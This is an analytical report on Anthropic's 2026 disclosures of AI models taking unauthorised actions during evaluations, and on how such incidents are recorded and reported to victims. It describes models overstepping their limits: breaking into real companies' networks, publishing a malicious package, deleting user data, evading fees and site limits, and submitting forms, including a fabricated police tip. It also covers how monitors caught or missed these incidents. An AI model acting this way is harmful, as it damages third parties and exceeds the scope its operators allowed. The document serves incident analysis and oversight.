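Anthropic's three cases all occurred in capture-the-flag tests, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. An outside company, Irregular, built the test environments. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but an accidental connection gave it access.

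In four runs of one test, the model Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the test's fictional company. In another test, an internal research model couldn't reach its target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into a real company's application. In a third test, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

On 9 September Anthropic published a much longer report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which added a fourth case. In January an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after it could not abort its task. Anthropic's first search missed this case, and staff found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation that was going to investigate. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked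 out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four cases and nothing else as severe. These figures help readers judge whether more cases are likely to exist, although a model from the same family as the ones under investigation did most of the reading.

The account of the harm also changed. In July Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.7 had taken credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. The September report adds that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Deletion is a different kind of harm from exposure, because the company has to restore the data as well as worry about who has seen it. Anthropic may have told the victim privately, but the July report didn't mention it.

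Both reports describe the conditions of the incidents well, covering the models' instructions, the lack of a list of permitted systems, the absence of the safeguards that protect released models, and the partner's role. They omit the victims' names, for understandable reasons, and as of September Anthropic had not yet studied the January case in as much depth as the others.

Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on the day it began its review. It later paused some training too, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Longer-term changes include monitors that can block an agent's actions as they happen, as well as the new requirements for testing partners.

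### One complete record

The Mythos 5 incident is the best documented of these cases because Anthropic published the transcript. The record below uses Anthropic's July and September reports. Entries that depend on someone's judgement or an approximate date have the status "estimated".

| Field | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Follow-up report, 9 September 2026; outside investigation agreed | Known |
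| Organisations | Anthropic (developer); Irregular (built the test) | Known |
| Model | Claude Mythos 5, with its safety training but without the cyber safeguards of released models | Known |
| Temperature and seed | None given in the July report | Unknown |
| Task and limits | Retrieve hidden data from a fictional company; told it had no internet access; no list of permitted systems | Known |
| Behaviour | Reached the internet at about action 30 of 1,881; published three versions of a malicious package; entered a security company's live database | Known |
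| Start | Between April and July 2026 | Estimated |
| Detection | 24 July, in a review of old transcripts | Known |
| Security company told | Between 27 July and 9 September | Estimated |
| End | Session timed out while the model was preparing another package | Known |
| Systems affected | 15 installed the package | Known |
| Owners of those systems | Security companies that install new packages in order to check them | Estimated |
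| Financial loss | No figure in the July report | Unknown |
| What limited the harm | The repository removed the package within about an hour | Known |
| Conditions in the test | Open internet connection; no stated scope; no monitoring that caught the run as it happened | Known |
| The model's contribution | Biased reasoning and recklessness | Estimated |
| Cause in training | Anthropic looked but found no single root cause | Unknown |
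| Corrective action | Blocking monitors, requirements for partners, new tests before release | Known |
| Evidence that it worked | In a simulated version, newer models took a severely harmful action in about 30 per cent of runs, against about 80 per cent for Mythos 5 | Estimated |

The start date comes from OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), which gives one date range for all three July cases. The notification date is uncertain because Anthropic contacted the three victims on 27 July but had reached only two when it published its report three days later, and it didn't say which two. By September it had notified everyone affected.

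The entry for how the incident ended is easy to overlook. A time limit stopped the model, and nobody at Anthropic knew there was anything to stop. Luck probably also limited the harm. If Anthropic is right about the 15 systems, their owners install suspicious software as part of their work and do it in isolated environments. An ordinary business that installed the package might have lost much more, so the potential harm deserves a higher rating than the actual harm.

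### A misconfigured test or a misaligned model

In July Anthropic mainly blamed the test. Claude's instructions had ruled out internet access, so the models assumed, arguably reasonably, that the real systems they found were part of the exercise. In September Anthropic revised this view and identified two faults in the models themselves, biased reasoning (reading the evidence selectively to justify an action) and recklessness (pressing on with a task even when this could cause harm). It also regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude had written.

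The first explanation remains in some other sources. The OECD's entry, dated eight days before the September report, gives misconfigured test environments as the cause. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* covers the September report but still concludes that the environment misled the model by accident "and the model believed it."

Anthropic's evidence against this reading comes mostly from experiments with the Mythos 5 transcript. In one, it showed each piece of tool output from the incident, without context, to a fresh copy of the model. The copies judged 79 per cent of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled only about 1 per cent that way. So the model could interpret the evidence correctly but rarely did so during the task.

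In another experiment, Anthropic edited the transcript just before Mythos 5 settled on its plan and let the model continue from there many times. When Anthropic added signs that the systems were real, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. But the share in which it took actions outside the test stayed at about 45 per cent. If the main cause had been a false belief that the systems weren't real, weakening that belief should have made those actions rarer.

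Belief still had some effect. When an added line stated explicitly that a host was on the public internet, the model never continued with its original route, but in 22 per cent of runs it searched for a simulated way to do the same thing.

The other two models behaved differently under similar conditions. Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. It was much less likely to continue when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal research model stopped on its own when it concluded that its target was real. In July, Anthropic found this somewhat reassuring because the model was the newest of the three. But when Anthropic reran that transcript in September, the model kept attacking in most runs.

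The evidence supports both causes. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, so the misconfiguration contributed. But when Mythos 5 and two newer models were put in the same situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 did severe harm far more often, a difference that the setup can't explain.

According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of a UK AI Security Institute test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately given the model internet access, so the incident did not result from an accidental connection. The institute has since stopped giving models internet access by default in such tests.

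The experiments call for caution because Anthropic used language models to grade most of the results and couldn't check all of them by hand, and because a model may behave unusually when somebody has edited its transcript. Anthropic was also investigating its own product. Its second conclusion is somewhat easier to believe because it is less flattering to the company than the first, but METR's investigation is a better check.

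The right fix depends on the cause. In July Anthropic thought that Claude probably wouldn't have gone online if its instructions had listed the permitted systems. A later experiment casts some doubt on how long such an instruction would keep working. A reminder of the limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of reruns if it came immediately before the model's next step, but in only 40 per cent if it came three steps earlier. The full run had 1,881 actions. However, Anthropic added the reminders near points where the model had taken harmful actions, and a clear rule at the beginning might have kept it from starting to take them. Developers would need to test the rule over runs of realistic length to find out.

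Anthropic also tested its monitors on the three incidents from its July report. The new blocking monitors caught them reliably. A different monitor, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed Mythos 5's behavior because it classified the environment as simulated, based on that reasoning. No existing report template would have required Anthropic to disclose this failure.

The fall from 80 to 30 per cent in the newer models is harder to interpret, because those models took harmful actions only after writing that their environment was simulated, which it was. The result doesn't show how often they would attack a real system. Even if it did, 30 per cent would be far too high to record the problem as solved.

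### What the victims needed to know

For the security company, the Mythos 5 incident was a break-in. One of its scanners installed a package, the company's credentials leaked, and an intruder used them to enter a live database. The company's report could list the scanner, the credentials, the database and the times of access, which is enough to begin a response. It would not include the model's task, the model's reasoning or the faulty test environment.

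To respond properly, a victim in this position would need to hear from the developer:

- which accounts and systems the agent entered, and when;
- what it read, copied, changed or deleted;
- whether the agent has stopped and whether it left anything behind;
- where the stolen credentials and data are now, and who has seen them;
- whom to call with questions.

The fourth item can create a conflict because a transcript of a break-in may contain stolen data, which the victim will want deleted, while investigators need the transcript intact. The developer could replace the sensitive parts in its working copies and keep the original in restricted storage for a fixed period. The victim should know about this arrangement, especially if an outside investigator will read the transcript or the developer plans to publish it.

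The victim also needs to know that the intruder was an AI agent in a test. Without that information, its security team may spend weeks looking for signs of blackmail or a sale of its data. Even if the team knew, it would still have to replace the stolen passwords.

It isn't always obvious who counts as a victim. Anthropic's July report counts three affected organisations, which apparently leaves out the owners of most of the roughly 9,000 targets the research model scanned. Leaving them out is defensible, since strangers scan internet addresses all the time, but a record should still give the number of targets so that anyone who finds the scan in old logs can identify it.

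The 2026 cases support part of Parnes's complaint that the October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA neglects these outsiders. A company can't use the recommended channel for third-party reports if it doesn't know anyone has broken in, and Anthropic's January case went unnoticed for about seven months. Coordination with affected parties is more useful, but only after the developer has found the incident. After finding the three July cases, Anthropic contacted the victims within three days, over a weekend, but the victims' main problem was the long delay before anyone looked for the incidents.

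### Forms that went to real offices

On 9 October Anthropic published another report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It covers four kinds of behaviour: running commands on other people's servers, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting data protected by a token or a fee, and evading limits on a web tool. Anthropic judged all of this much less severe than the break-ins and described the real-world impact so far as minimal.

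However, the cases that Anthropic described in detail arose during more ordinary work, such as web searches, scientific analysis and filling in forms, according to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum. In one, a model that couldn't reach a university's research tool ran commands on the university's server. In another, Mythos 5 queried a state agency's database without paying the fee during a statistics project. Anthropic had argued in September that the behaviour in its hacking tests was unlikely to arise in ordinary use. The October cases are milder, but they weaken that argument.

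Anthropic didn't name the organisations, partly because they had asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Journalists identified one almost immediately. Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026) quotes the New York Times naming the State Department, whose website had received the visa applications. A reader who knew of the case only from Anthropic's report might take the State Department's visa forms for a separate incident. Anthropic could have prevented this by giving each case a reference number for others to cite.

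One of the 20 visa applications was submitted in May and the other 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The first harmed nobody and might have seemed too trivial to record, but if someone had noticed and recorded it, Anthropic would have had more than two months to prevent the rest.

Anthropic attributes most of the October cases to what it calls "persistence", meaning that Claude works around an obstacle when it can't complete a task as given. This fits the visa applications, because the practice form had failed to load. Anthropic again blames both the test and the model. It thinks that specifying the permitted targets and actions might have prevented some of the failures, but notes that people give models vague tasks every day.

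Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that, in response, Anthropic cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that Anthropic built tools which blocked every case in the report when it tested them. Blocking known cases is a sensible minimum, but engineers who already know the cases can easily build something that stops them. The tools' performance on cases their designers hadn't seen, and how often they block legitimate work, would be more informative.

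### Two delays in Philadelphia

In one of the October cases, which did not involve an obstacle, Anthropic had asked a small model, Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model wrote in the form, "I recall seeing someone matching the description", although the site contained no description of a suspect. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

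The instructions had banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but Anthropic wrote that they "did not rule out form submissions". Nothing had blocked the model, so persistence is a poor explanation for what it did. Anthropic thinks Claude was apparently just producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone, but said further analysis might change this view.

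The police found the tip in their records only after Anthropic had told them about it. The website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). ABC News adds that officials didn't explain why, so it is unclear whether the filter would stop another false tip or caught this one by chance. It would be fair for Anthropic to describe the actual harm as minimal and for the police to call the incident serious, since a detective might have spent days on an invented witness if the website had forwarded the tip.

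The police also called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the tip unacceptable. This combines two delays with different causes:

| Step | Date | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Model submits the tip | 18 July | |
| Anthropic discovers it | 28 September | 72 |
| Anthropic tells the police | 7 October | 9 |

Anthropic took 72 days to discover the incident because nobody had looked at the evidence, which it had from the first night. If staff had reviewed such runs every week and spotted the tip, they could have discovered the incident about 65 days sooner. Anthropic then chose to wait nine days before reporting it. A legal deadline of 72 hours from discovery would have shortened that wait by six days.

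Anthropic explained the nine-day delay by saying that it shared the finding as soon as it completed its technical review. A review can be a good reason to delay publication, but it is a weaker reason to delay telling the police, who could have checked their records with only the date, the website and the text of the tip. Anthropic could have sent the results of its review later. The reason to tell the police quickly would have been much stronger if a detective had received the tip, and Anthropic could not have known on 28 September that none had.

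Bot Mutiny points out that news organisations date the notification to 7 October, while a note at the end of Anthropic's report gives 8 October. TechCrunch's account may explain the difference, since it reports that Anthropic alerted the police on the 7th and met them the next day. A form with separate fields for the first contact and the full findings could record both dates.
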